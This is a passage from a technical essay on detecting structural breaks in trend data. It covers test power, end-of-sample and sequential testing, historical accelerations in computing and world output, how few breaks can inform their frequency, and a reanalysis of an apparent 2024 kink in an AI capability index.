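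A break of "95% intensity" is just large enough to be significant at the 5% level if the analyst knows the date and the estimate equals the true change. Random error pushes the estimate above or below that threshold equally often, so a test with a known date would detect such a break about half the time. The two best tests that had to search for the date detected it less than 40% of the time. Both average the evidence from all candidate dates, but one gives more weight to the dates where a break fits best.

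A version of the sup-F test did worse than those two, mainly because the standard threshold was too strict for series of this length. Its false-positive rate was only about two thirds of the intended rate, and its power was lower as a result. With corrected thresholds, it roughly matched the other two.

The CUSUM test performed worst. It adds up a model's forecast errors and signals a break when the total crosses a boundary. At the 10% significance level, it found even the largest breaks in the study only 25% of the time, and a newer version found them about 50% of the time. A test given the break date would have found them about 95% of the time. Even with 100 observations, the lack of a CUSUM signal is therefore very weak evidence that no break occurred.

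El-Shagi and Giesen also varied the distribution of the errors. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally very large, significantly affected every test they tried, while lopsided errors did little additional harm. Heavy tails are plausible in benchmark data, because a faulty test set-up can make one model's score badly wrong.

### Breaks in the last few points

Busetti (2012), in *On detecting end-of-sample instabilities*, noted that stability tests are likely to have low power when the change comes near the end of the record. He proposed searching only the last part of the record, or giving later dates more weight. When the date of a late change was unknown, tests designed for randomly drifting coefficients generally performed best, even if the true change was a single step.

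McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, shows that a break is hard to detect when only a few observations follow it. He took series of 800 observations, raised the level by one standard deviation of the random shocks shortly before the end, and ran a Chow test at the correct date. The test detected the change 17% of the time with one observation after it, 28% with two, 51% with four, 80% with eight and 98% with 16. These rates are almost exactly what the normal distribution gives for comparing the average of the new observations with a perfectly known old level. The 780 or more observations before the change therefore could not make up for a shortage of observations after it.

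Guessing the date wrongly made matters worse. When the true change came four observations before the end, power depended on how many observations the analyst assigned to the new regime:

| Observations treated as new (true number: 4) | Power |
|---|---|
| 120 | 6% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 8 | 41% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 17% |

The first row corresponds to testing the last 15% of the record, which begins at the latest break date that a search with standard trimming would consider. When only four of 120 observations change, the effect on the full sample is too small to detect.

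McCracken also simulated a test that checks whether recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. With two new observations, its false-positive rate was about 31% instead of 5%, whether the record had 100 or 1,600 observations.

A Chow test with very few new points relies on the errors being normally distributed. Andrews's end-of-sample test avoids this assumption by taking its threshold from earlier data in the same record. The analyst computes a statistic for the last m points, where m may be as small as one, and a similar statistic for every earlier run of m consecutive points. If the latest run departs from the fitted model more than almost all earlier runs did, the test rejects stability. The errors may be correlated and need not be normal, as long as their behaviour was stable before the suspected change. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extended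 the idea to models with time trends and random walks.

Short technology records give this method few earlier runs for comparison. A record of 16 points, with three of them after the suspected break, has only 11 earlier runs of three. The latest run would outrank all 11 by chance about one time in 12, so even the most extreme result isn't significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level takes at least 19 earlier runs, and more in practice because overlapping runs share data points. The test also detects instability of any kind, so it can't distinguish a lasting slope change from a few unusually good models.

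McCracken points out that tests of this type are inconsistent in the technical sense, because if the number of new points stays fixed, lengthening the old record never brings their power to 100%. They can still have reasonable power when the change is large.

### Checking after every new release

The obvious response to low power is to wait for more data and test again, but each additional test is another chance for a false alarm.

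Suppose the old trend is known and still holds. After each new model, an analyst tests at the 5% level whether the average error of all the models since a chosen date differs from zero. The probability of at least one false alarm is 5% after one check, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. It grows more slowly than it would for independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, pointed out that if an analyst keeps repeating a one-off test, the probability of a false alarm approaches one. They designed boundaries for the test statistic that limit the overall probability of a false alarm however long the monitoring continues.

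For ten planned checks, a constant threshold of 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The threshold can also vary over time. One that starts high and falls later makes early false alarms rare, but it is slow to detect an early break. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2011), in *Sequential Testing with Uniformly Distributed Size*, observe that controlling the total risk does not determine how the threshold should vary, and they propose thresholds that spread the risk evenly over the monitoring period.

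A simple calculation shows how long detection should take. Assume that the old trend and the break date are known, that r measurements arrive each year, and that the growth rate has changed by d. Each new point lies further from the old trend than the last, and the information about d grows with the sum of the squared times since the break, which after τ years is about rτ³/3. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors, for 80% power at the 5% level, gives

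τ = (23.5 · σ² / (r · d²))^(1/3)

In the invented series, with two readings a year and errors of half a doubling, the delay is about 1.4 years. Monthly readings with independent errors would cut it to roughly nine months, so six times as many readings would reduce the delay by less than half. Raising the threshold to allow for ten checks adds about 14% to the delay, which is fairly small compared with the effect of the noise.

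Uncertainty about the old trend also lengthens the delay. If the old regime lasted A years, the delay rises from τ to τ/(1 − τ/A). If A is at most τ, the test never reaches 80% power, because the old growth rate remains too uncertain to compare with the new one.

### The Rosetta Stone simulation

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could detect an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated AI models with capabilities they chose, generated benchmark scores from those capabilities, and checked whether the method could recover the acceleration from the scores alone.

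In the example settings, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises by 0.35 units a year until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The difficulty of the 30 benchmarks rises at the original rate throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and the simulation discards scores close to 0% or 100%. The method then estimates every model's capability from the remaining scores. A second step fits a line with one kink, mainly to the frontier models, and estimates the date of the kink. It reports an acceleration if the later slope is more than a set multiple of the earlier one.

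In the illustrated run, this procedure detected the doubling about three months after it began. Across the runs with baseline noise in which all models accelerated, the delay was two to three months. Ho and colleagues also varied the noise, the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times the old rate) and the share of models that sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. (The appendix gives the smaller share as a tenth and lists different sizes of acceleration, so it is uncertain exactly which runs produced these averages.)

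The delay formula accounts well for the effect of noise. Delay grows as σ to the power 2/3, so an eightfold rise in noise multiplies it by 8^(2/3), or 4.0. The formula also gets the absolute delay about right, giving 2.4 months with the example settings and all 60 models a year. That agreement is partly luck, because Ho and colleagues used mostly frontier models, which should slow detection, and a much laxer criterion than a 5% test, which should speed it up.

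The formula does not correctly predict how the detection delay depends on the size of the acceleration. Quadrupling the growth rate adds three times as much slope as doubling it, and multiplying it by eight adds seven times as much, so under the formula the delays should fall to about 48% and 27% of the delay for a doubling. In the simulations, size made little difference. This may be because the procedure uses the ratio of two slopes without accounting for how precisely they are estimated. A line fitted to a few new models can produce a high ratio by chance, which may explain some of the quick detections of a doubling.

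The runs with no acceleration support that suspicion. On average, the procedure reported an acceleration in 38% of them, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Epoch AI's public summary describes detection within two to three months as reliable and does not mention this false-positive rate. The paper is more careful. It calls the detection method ad hoc, recommends it only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study, and suggests that sequential testing methods might do better.

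With a false positive rate of 38%, a detection is only weak evidence of an acceleration. If an observer thought an acceleration had a 10% chance of being under way, a detection would raise that to only 23%, even if the procedure never missed a real one. Tightening the criterion to a 5% false positive rate would lengthen the detection delay by about two thirds, from three months to five, based on the reasoning behind the delay formula.

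Several of the simulation's assumptions are also kinder than real data:

- **Number of useful models.** The 17 ECI records came from 149 models. If the example's 60 models a year yielded records at that rate and only records counted, the formula's delay would double to about five months.
- **Length of the old regime.** The simulation has seven years of data before the break, while benchmark data are dense only from 2023. With one year of data before the break, those five months become more than eight.
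- **Independent errors.** In the real data, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. Models from one developer therefore share errors, and several of them in a row can look like a change of trend.
- **Random choice of benchmarks.** Real models have about as many scores each as the simulated ones, but developers and evaluators choose which tests to run.
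- **A clean, sudden break.** All the affected models speed up on one day and by the same factor. A gradual acceleration would stay close to the old trend for longer.

Ho and colleagues' printed equation for the simulated capabilities also includes noise only before the break. This may be a misprint, but if the code omits noise after the break too, the acceleration was unrealistically easy to detect in the simulations.

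### Weak tests mislead in both directions

A test result should change a reader's mind only to the extent that its probability depends on whether a break occurred. In the earlier example of 20 points over four years, a reader might initially think the growth rate is as likely to have doubled as to have stayed the same. If the possible kink is in the middle of the record, a non-significant result lowers that reader's probability of a break from 50% to 22%. It lowers it only to 44% if 80% of the record precedes the kink, and to 49% if 90% does.

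A confidence interval shows how weak the test is, which the phrase "no significant break" does not. Suppose 80% of the record comes before the kink and the estimated slope change is 0.2 doublings a year. The 95% interval then runs from −1.3 to 1.7. The old growth rate was 1 doubling a year, so the data are compatible with both a complete halt and growth at more than two and a half times the old rate.

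A significant result from a weak test has a different fault. The estimate has to be large to pass the threshold, so among real breaks of a given size, the test reports mainly those that chance happened to exaggerate. In the table below the true change is always 1.0:

| Share of the record before the kink | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
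| 80% | 26% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 9% | 3.5 | 4.3 |

In the last row, every significant estimate is at least three and a half times the true size, and about 7% have the wrong sign, indicating a slowdown when growth has doubled. Estimates of a newly reported acceleration will therefore tend to shrink as more data arrive, even if the acceleration is real.

These figures assume a known break date. Searching for the date adds to the exaggeration, because the search tends to pick dates where chance has widened the gap between the two slopes. Elliott and Müller (2008) show that treating an estimated break date as the true one makes tests on the parameters before and after the break reject too often, unless the break is large. For a short record, the published interval around the new growth rate is therefore likely to be too narrow as well as centred too high.

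## Breaks in historical records, and how little a few episodes say about their frequency

Records of technology and economic output go back decades or centuries, much further than any AI benchmark. Some contain breaks so large that any reasonable test would detect them. But even a very long record rarely contains more than two or three of these breaks, so researchers can be confident that one happened and still know very little about how often they happen.

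### A small change in 650 months

Hansen looked for breaks in monthly growth of US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing between 1947 and 2001. His model relates each month's growth to the previous month's:

yₜ = c + ρ·yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Growth then averages c/(1 − ρ) in the long run. Because y is a growth rate, a lasting change in this average changes the slope of productivity. Hansen found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, when growth sped up, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and the early 1980s.

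Even with 650 months of data, the dates are fragile. *US Labor Productivity*, a documentation page for a statistical software package, fits the same model to the same series and lists the best dates for each number of breaks:

| Breaks | Best dates | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |
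| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,194 |

None of these dates falls inside Hansen's interval of 1992 to 1996. The best single date, December 1981, is also in the model with four breaks, but not in the models with two or three.

The evidence for even one break depends on the method. Adding a break in December 1981 lowers the residual sum of squares by less than 3%, but the series has so many months that the F statistic is about 9.2, well above Andrews's 5% threshold of 5.86 for a break date chosen by searching the data. BIC slightly favours no break, but only because the software counts the break date as a parameter. The F statistic assumes that the error variance stayed constant for 54 years, which is doubtful enough that Hansen tested it separately.

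The documentation also shows how slow detection can be in practice. Two versions of a CUSUM monitor, calibrated on data from 1964 to 1979, check the later months one at a time. One signals a break in August 1998 and the other in May 2000, about four and six years after the middle of Hansen's interval.

Those delays are long compared with the period of fast growth. In the wider US business sector, labour productivity grew by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% a year from 2004 to 2015. If durable-goods manufacturing followed a similar course, a monitor would have taken roughly half of the fast period to detect it.

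Benati (2007), in *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, allowed the underlying growth rate to drift as well as jump. The results already indicated that the US acceleration had levelled off. They also showed a marked slowdown in the eurozone from the early 1980s, a gradual decline with no single break date that brought underlying growth down to 0.9% a year by the end of 2004.

*Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that the evidence for a slowdown in Canadian productivity growth since 1990 is mixed, and that the conclusion changes considerably from year to year as statistical agencies revise old figures and add new ones. An analyst who runs a break test only once, on the latest edition of a series, would not see these changes.

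### Breaks too large to miss

The cost of computing changed course much more sharply. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the price and performance of 253 devices, from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006. He measured performance in standard calculations per second, relative to a person working by hand. Over the period, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

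Nordhaus searched for the most likely date of a single break and found 1944, though he could not rule out neighbouring years. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, allowing its slope to change every ten years from 1945. The table gives the logarithmic rates, which for fast declines are larger than ordinary yearly percentages.

| Period | Fall in cost, % a year | Years for cost to halve | Size of the change at the start, in standard errors |
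|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 115 | |
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| After 1995 | 61 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The early decline of 0.6% a year has a standard error of 1.0, so Nordhaus could not distinguish it from no decline. The accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are both more than six standard errors from zero, far more than any plausible correction for searching for break dates would require. The slowdown between them is much less certain. A second method, comparing typical machines from each decade, also showed a slowdown, but in the 1960s and 1970s. Nordhaus left its timing and cause unresolved.

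The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the earliest machines differed by up to a factor of three. But errors of that size can't explain the break, because a threefold error spread over the 90 years from 1850 to 1940 would change the estimated slope by only about 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with a break of 44.5 points.

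A change of measure is a more serious worry. Nordhaus measured performance mainly by the speed of addition until about 1944, then by broader measures, and from the 1980s by modern benchmarks. The two accelerations fall close to the two main changes of measure.

He checked for this in several ways. From 1900 to 1978 his index grew at nearly the same rate as the speed of addition alone, so the change of measure is unlikely to have created the break of the 1940s. His colleague Ray Fair also timed a modern personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person working by hand, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. This agreement rules out a large cumulative drift in the index, but it is a weaker check on when the second acceleration happened.

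Growth in the computation used to train AI systems also accelerated. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 (95% interval 16 to 31) and every 5.6 months from 2010 (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2). They calculated these intervals by resampling the systems 1,000 times and, each time, multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

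Sevilla and colleagues split the record around 2010 largely because of the history of the field, including when researchers began training large models on graphics chips. They did not run a formal break test, but if the published intervals are roughly right, the growth rates before and after the split differ by about ten standard errors. A difference that large would easily remain significant after a penalty for searching over break dates. Only 19 systems precede the split, but this matters less than it otherwise would because they span nearly six decades and the change is so large.

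The date of the break remains uncertain. The trend does not jump between the two regimes, and starting the new one in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the growth rates, as one would expect from a kink.

Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a second, different kind of break. From late 2015, beginning with the Go-playing system AlphaGo, a group of large models used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the main trend. This looks like a level shift for one group of models, while the compute used by the others kept doubling every five to six months. The evidence for this break is much weaker than for the first. Sevilla and colleagues decided by eye which systems belonged to the group, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

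Shorter records had already produced contradictory accounts of the same period. Amodei and Hernandez (2018) used 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues, who had far more data, attribute both results to small samples and to treating large and ordinary models as a single trend. Their data set does not show the acceleration or the abrupt slowdown in the form the earlier studies suggested.

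When only record-setting models are used, the acceleration is still clear, but the estimate of its size is much less precise because the later period has so few records. The ten record-setting models before 2010 have a doubling time of about 20 months, with an interval of 14 to 30. The seven between 2009 and 2016 have a doubling time of about 7 months, with an interval of 3 to 12.

Later data suggest that the fast regime has continued. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or doubled every 5.6 months, the same as in the 2022 study. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models. Epoch AI also reports growth of about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. The 4.4-fold rate lies inside that interval, so these figures give no good evidence of another slope change.

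The largest training runs cannot keep growing at this pace indefinitely unless sales of computing power grow faster. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If both rates continued, the largest runs would take up twice as large a share of new chips every year.

### Jumps in 37 technology trends

Studies of single technologies cannot show how common breaks are. The research group AI Impacts tried to measure this in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), which examined 37 technology trends. The researchers measured each suspected jump by how many years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. They found ten events they considered robust, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Another 53 events were smaller or less certain.

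The ten breaks include the steamship Great Eastern, which was far larger than earlier ships, and the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy for their weight than any earlier explosive. About a third of the trends contained at least one break. Averaged over the trends, breaks occurred about once every thousand years.

The survey measured jumps, most of which are level shifts, so that rate does not apply directly to breaks in the pace of progress. After a jump, a technology may even stop improving while its competitors catch up.

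The size of a jump also depends on how the researcher extends the old trend. A hypothetical technology's performance might double every ten years, from 1 unit to 8, and then jump to 64. On an exponential trend, the jump is three doublings, or 30 years of progress. On a straight line from 1 unit to 8, performance rose by 7 units in 30 years, so the 56-unit jump equals 240 years of progress. The jump would count as one of the large discontinuities only on the straight-line trend.

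AI Impacts looked for discontinuities and chose many trends because somebody suspected that they contained one. Its researchers therefore treat the share of these trends with a large jump as, at best, an upper bound on the share for technology in general. The search helped show whether such jumps happen and how large they can be, but it was not designed to estimate how often they happen.

### World output, with anywhere from zero to three breaks

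The longest growth record, total world output, is also the one whose breaks are most disputed. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates covering two million years. One of his models combines three modes of growth, each with its own constant doubling time:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
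| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The world economy as a whole has not reached the last rate, because in this model it still mixes farming with industry.

Hanson then used the two past transitions to speculate about a third. Each mode had increased world output by a factor of a few hundred before the next one took over. At industry's rate of 6.3 years per doubling, output would grow that much in about 50 years, so a new mode could plausibly appear within a century. If the speed-up resembled the earlier ones, output would then double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson called this only a weak suggestion.

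The two known speed-ups between modes are weak evidence about the size of the next one. If speed-ups follow a normal distribution on a log scale, these two values give a 95% prediction interval for the next speed-up of 0.52 to about 68,000. This corresponds to doubling times from 12 years, which is slower than the industrial mode, to 49 minutes. Two numbers can easily be similar by chance, so the similarity of the two known speed-ups is weak evidence of a regular pattern.

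David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, described the same history without any transitions. In his model, the growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets larger:

dY/dt ≈ s·Y^(1 + B)

Y is world output, s sets the overall pace, and B determines how much the growth rate rises as output grows. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and in the median projection of the full model, which includes random shocks, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast, since no economy can produce an infinite amount.

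In this model, growth has accelerated enormously without a single structural break, because s and B never changed.

World growth has not accelerated over the past half-century, although Roodman's curve predicts that it should have, and growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the curve predicts. Hanson's modes easily explain both facts as a transition followed by steady growth. Roodman replies that his model includes random shocks with lasting effects, so several decades above or below the central path are not decisive evidence against it. A defender of the smooth model can add that Hanson's version owes much of its fit to extra parameters, because each new mode has its own growth rate and starting point. With enough modes, a sum of exponentials can imitate almost any smooth acceleration, and Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials also fitted his data well.

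In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued that the ancient data are too poor to support either account. He traced one widely used set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In his view, growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but the evidence fits a one-off transition at least as well as it fits a smooth acceleration that had been under way for millennia.

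Garfinkel's objection has less force over very long periods. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of output for 10,000 BC would change average growth over the next 10,000 years by only 0.02 percentage points a year. Average growth was therefore certainly very slow for most of human history, and it later became much faster. But the dispute is about how growth changed in between, and there the objection holds. Over 1,000 years, a tenfold error changes the estimated growth rate by 0.23 points a year. That is three times the growth rate of Hanson's farming mode, so we cannot tell from the data whether growth accelerated within that mode.

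Whatever caused the past acceleration may also no longer operate. In one standard explanation, more people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and the cycle repeated. But richer societies began to have fewer children, which weakened the link between better technology and population growth. If this explanation is right, even a perfect fit to the past would not justify extending Roodman's curve unless something else had replaced population growth in the cycle.

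### The arithmetic of two or three breaks

Suppose an analyst can agree with everyone else on a count. The simplest model assumes that breaks arrive independently at a constant rate. If a record of a given length contains λ breaks on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

Suppose the number of breaks in a record follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If an analyst observes two breaks, the 95% interval for λ runs from 0.24 to 7.2. With λ at 0.24, two or more breaks would occur only 2.5% of the time, and with λ at 7.2, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

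| Breaks observed | Compatible expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |

Nordhaus's record covers 156 years and contains two clear accelerations. The interval for their rate runs from one in about 640 years to one in about 22 years. At the observed rate, the probability of at least one more in the next decade would be 12%, but anything from 1.5% to 37% is compatible with the count.

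An analyst can get a single figure by starting from a prior. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which acts like an imaginary earlier record with a breaks in b years. After k real breaks in T real years, the estimated rate is

(a + k) / (b + T)

Suppose an analyst starts by treating all break rates as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary break in zero years to the record. The probability of another acceleration in the next decade is then 17%. A sceptic who instead adds one imaginary break in 500 years would put it at 4%, and someone impressed by the recent pace of technology who adds three in 30 years would put it at 23%.

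Whether the rate of breaks is measured per year or per doubling of output can matter even more than the prior. Hanson counts two transitions in two million years. At a constant rate per year, the chance of another in the next century is about 0.01%. But the rate might instead be constant per doubling of output. If hunting and farming lasted about eight doublings each, and industry has had about seven so far, there have been two transitions in 23 doublings. At growth of 3% a year, a century contains about 4.3 doublings, and the chance of a transition rises to about 31%. Two transitions are far too few to show which assumption is right.

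There is also little reason to expect breaks to occur at a constant rate, however time is measured. They might become more common as more people do research, or less common once a field has used up its easy improvements. A model with a changing rate would need at least one more parameter, and two or three breaks are barely enough to estimate a constant rate.

### When pooling helps

Pooling several technologies gives more breaks to count. Suppose researchers examine 50 technologies for a century each and find 50 breaks in total. If all the technologies have the same break rate, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.74 to 1.32 breaks per century, which is much narrower than any one technology's record could provide.

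But the interval is for the average rate across technologies, and individual rates may vary widely around it. Suppose they follow a gamma distribution with the same mean of one break per century and a shape parameter of 0.5, so that many technologies have rates near zero and a few have rates far above the mean. The middle 95% of technologies then have rates between 0.001 and 5.0 per century. Studying thousands more technologies would give a very precise estimate of the average, but the rate for a new technology with no record of its own would still be uncertain across that whole range.

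With enough technologies, we can tell from the number of breaks in each which case is closer to the truth. If all 50 share a rate of one break per century, about 18 should have no break. Under the wide distribution, about 29 should have none, and the variance of the counts should be three times as large. With only five technologies, the expected numbers without a break are 1.8 and 2.9, which are too close to distinguish the two cases.

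Researchers can use a hierarchical model to estimate both the average break rate and how much the rate differs between technologies. The forecast for each technology then lies between the rate in its own record and the group average. The group average has little influence when a technology's record is long or when technologies differ greatly. The Bayesian break model of Pesaran and colleagues applies the same idea to the regimes of a single series.

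Pooling also assumes that breaks in different technologies are independent. Wartime research spending contributed heavily to the 1940s breaks in both computing and explosives. Productivity growth slowed in many rich countries around the oil shocks of the 1970s. At the extreme, 20 series that all changed for the same reason are 20 measurements of one episode. Counting every affected technology or country as a separate episode would therefore make the interval much narrower than the evidence justifies.

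### Which records get studied, and what counts as one episode

Researchers tend to study a series because something striking happened to it. A technology that improved by 3% a year for a century attracts little attention, so published histories overrepresent breaks. The size of the bias can be calculated in a simple case. If researchers study only technologies with at least one break, and all technologies share a rate of λ per century, the average number of breaks in the records they study will be

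λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

Suppose researchers study only century-long records that contain at least one break, and find an average of 1.2 breaks per record. If breaks follow a Poisson distribution, the estimated rate λ is only 0.38 breaks per century, not 1.2, because records without breaks were excluded. If every record they study has exactly one break, the best estimate of λ is zero, because the selection rule guaranteed the first break in each record and only further breaks provide information about the rate.

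AI Impacts did not select trends this strictly, since most of its trends had no large, robust jump. No formula can correct its rate, though, because nobody knows how much a suspected discontinuity raised a trend's chance of being included in the survey. A better sample would start with a list of technologies chosen without looking at their growth, and would also count those without jumps.

The starting date of a record can introduce a similar bias. If an analyst starts the computing record in 1940, just before the first acceleration, it contains two accelerations in 66 years, more than twice the rate in the full record. This bias can also be unintentional, because systematic measurement often begins when a technology starts to improve quickly.

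Even for a fixed record, the number of breaks depends on what the analyst is prepared to count:

| Record | Fewest breaks | Most breaks | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity in durable goods, 1947–2001 | 0 | 3 | Whether weak evidence is enough |
| Cost of computing, 1850–2006 | 1 | 3 | Whether to allow several breaks and include the slowdown |
| AI training compute, 1952–2022 | 1 | 2 | Whether large models form a separate trend |
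| World output, two million years | 0 | 3 | Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps |

Two of the ten largest jumps in the AI Impacts survey are transatlantic telegraph cables, laid in 1858 and 1866. The first failed within weeks, and messages went back to travelling by ship until the second worked. The two cables could count as two breaks, or as one break with a failed first attempt.

The Poisson intervals are calculated from a fixed count, so they don't include uncertainty about the count itself. For the cost of computing, a count of one gives a lower limit on the rate of about one break in 6,200 years, while a count of three gives an upper limit of about one in 18 years. An analyst who considers both counts defensible has to allow for any rate between those limits.

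## What break tests find in public measures of AI capability

Public measures of AI capability go back only a few years, so analysts must look for breaks in short lists of record-setting models. Epoch AI published the scores behind its search for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so anyone can repeat the calculation and see which models the result depends on.

### The kink of April 2024

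The standard index leaves out models from before 2023. Epoch AI's analysts relaxed that rule to get a longer history, with 17 records between December 2021 and November 2025. They fitted a line with a single kink, trying 5,000 candidate dates for the kink and excluding the first and last tenth of that history. A kink at 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

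The kink lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, with the break date counted as a parameter. Epoch AI did not report an F statistic, but the AIC values imply one. The kinked model has two more parameters than the single line, so

17 ln(S₁/S₂) = 48.8 − 43.6 + 4 = 9.2

where S₁ is the residual sum of the single line and S₂ that of the kinked one. S₂ is therefore 58% of S₁, which means that the kink removes 42% of the residual sum. With one added coefficient and 14 degrees of freedom, F is 0.42/(0.58/14), or about 10.

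If Epoch AI had fixed the break date in advance, the 5% threshold for F would be 4.6. For a date found by searching, Andrews's table gives roughly 9 when one coefficient can change. Neither threshold fits this record exactly, because both assume independent errors of constant size. Andrews's table also assumes a long record and was not designed for a kink, where the two trend lines must meet. Searching for a kink lowers the threshold for a long record to about 7, but having only 17 points raises it to about 9.5 if they are evenly spaced. With even spacing and independent errors of constant size, an F of 10 has a p-value of about 4%, so the kink is only just significant at the 5% level.

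Correlated errors could undo that result. Neighbouring residuals from the kinked line have a correlation of about 0.2. If the errors themselves are that correlated, the long-record correction divides F by 1.5, reducing it to about 6.7.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records with replacement 2,000 times. The kinked line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages show how much the preference for a kink depends on particular models. They are not p-values, because the resamples come from the real data, not from data simulated without a break. A typical resample also contains only 11 different models, some of them repeated and treated as independent evidence.

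### What the result owes to GPT-4

The kinked line fits the early scores much worse than the later ones. Refitting the published data shows that the first six records account for about 80% of the line's residual sum. Four of those six models came out between December 2021 and March 2022, with scores from 104 to 119. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, because many have very wide confidence intervals, but says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

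A refit without those four models still supports the acceleration, but its estimated size is very different. With the kink at the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, growth rises from 1.3 to 16 points a year, and the F statistic is about 41, up from 10 before the refit. The growth rate before the kink now depends on just two models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.8 points higher almost a year later.

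That gap is far less certain than an F of 41 suggests. The published interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133. If its true score were five points lower, the index would have grown by about 6 points a year between the two models, and the later pace would be less than three times as fast, rather than 12 times. GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead of other models when it was released. A record that starts with an exceptional model looks flat at first, even if the underlying pace is constant, because other developers need time to catch up.

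The 17 records give reasonable evidence that growth was faster after early 2024 than in the year before, but they can't establish how much faster. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3.1 times, comes from the longer record.

### A kink or a curve

A break test compares one line with two, so it can favour two lines even when the trend follows neither. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a trend accelerates smoothly, a break test on a long enough record will reject the single line and return a break date, even though the trend did not change abruptly on that date.

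Epoch AI's first analysis did not compare the kink with a smooth curve. Adding a quadratic to the comparison, fitted to the same 17 scores, gives:

| Model | Residual sum | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic curve | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Kinked line | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The kink does best, but only slightly better than the quadratic. The quadratic's F statistic is about 4.5, just below the critical value of 4.6, so a direct test on the same data narrowly fails to detect smooth acceleration.

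More data may not show which curve a trend follows. Vera-Valdés used 672 months of temperatures in five data sets to compare a quadratic with a gentler curve based on t·log t. With the best-fitting straight line removed from each curve, the remainders had a correlation of 0.97, so testing for one curve was almost the same as testing for the other. When Vera-Valdés estimated the shape from the data, the estimates of curvature became several times less precise.

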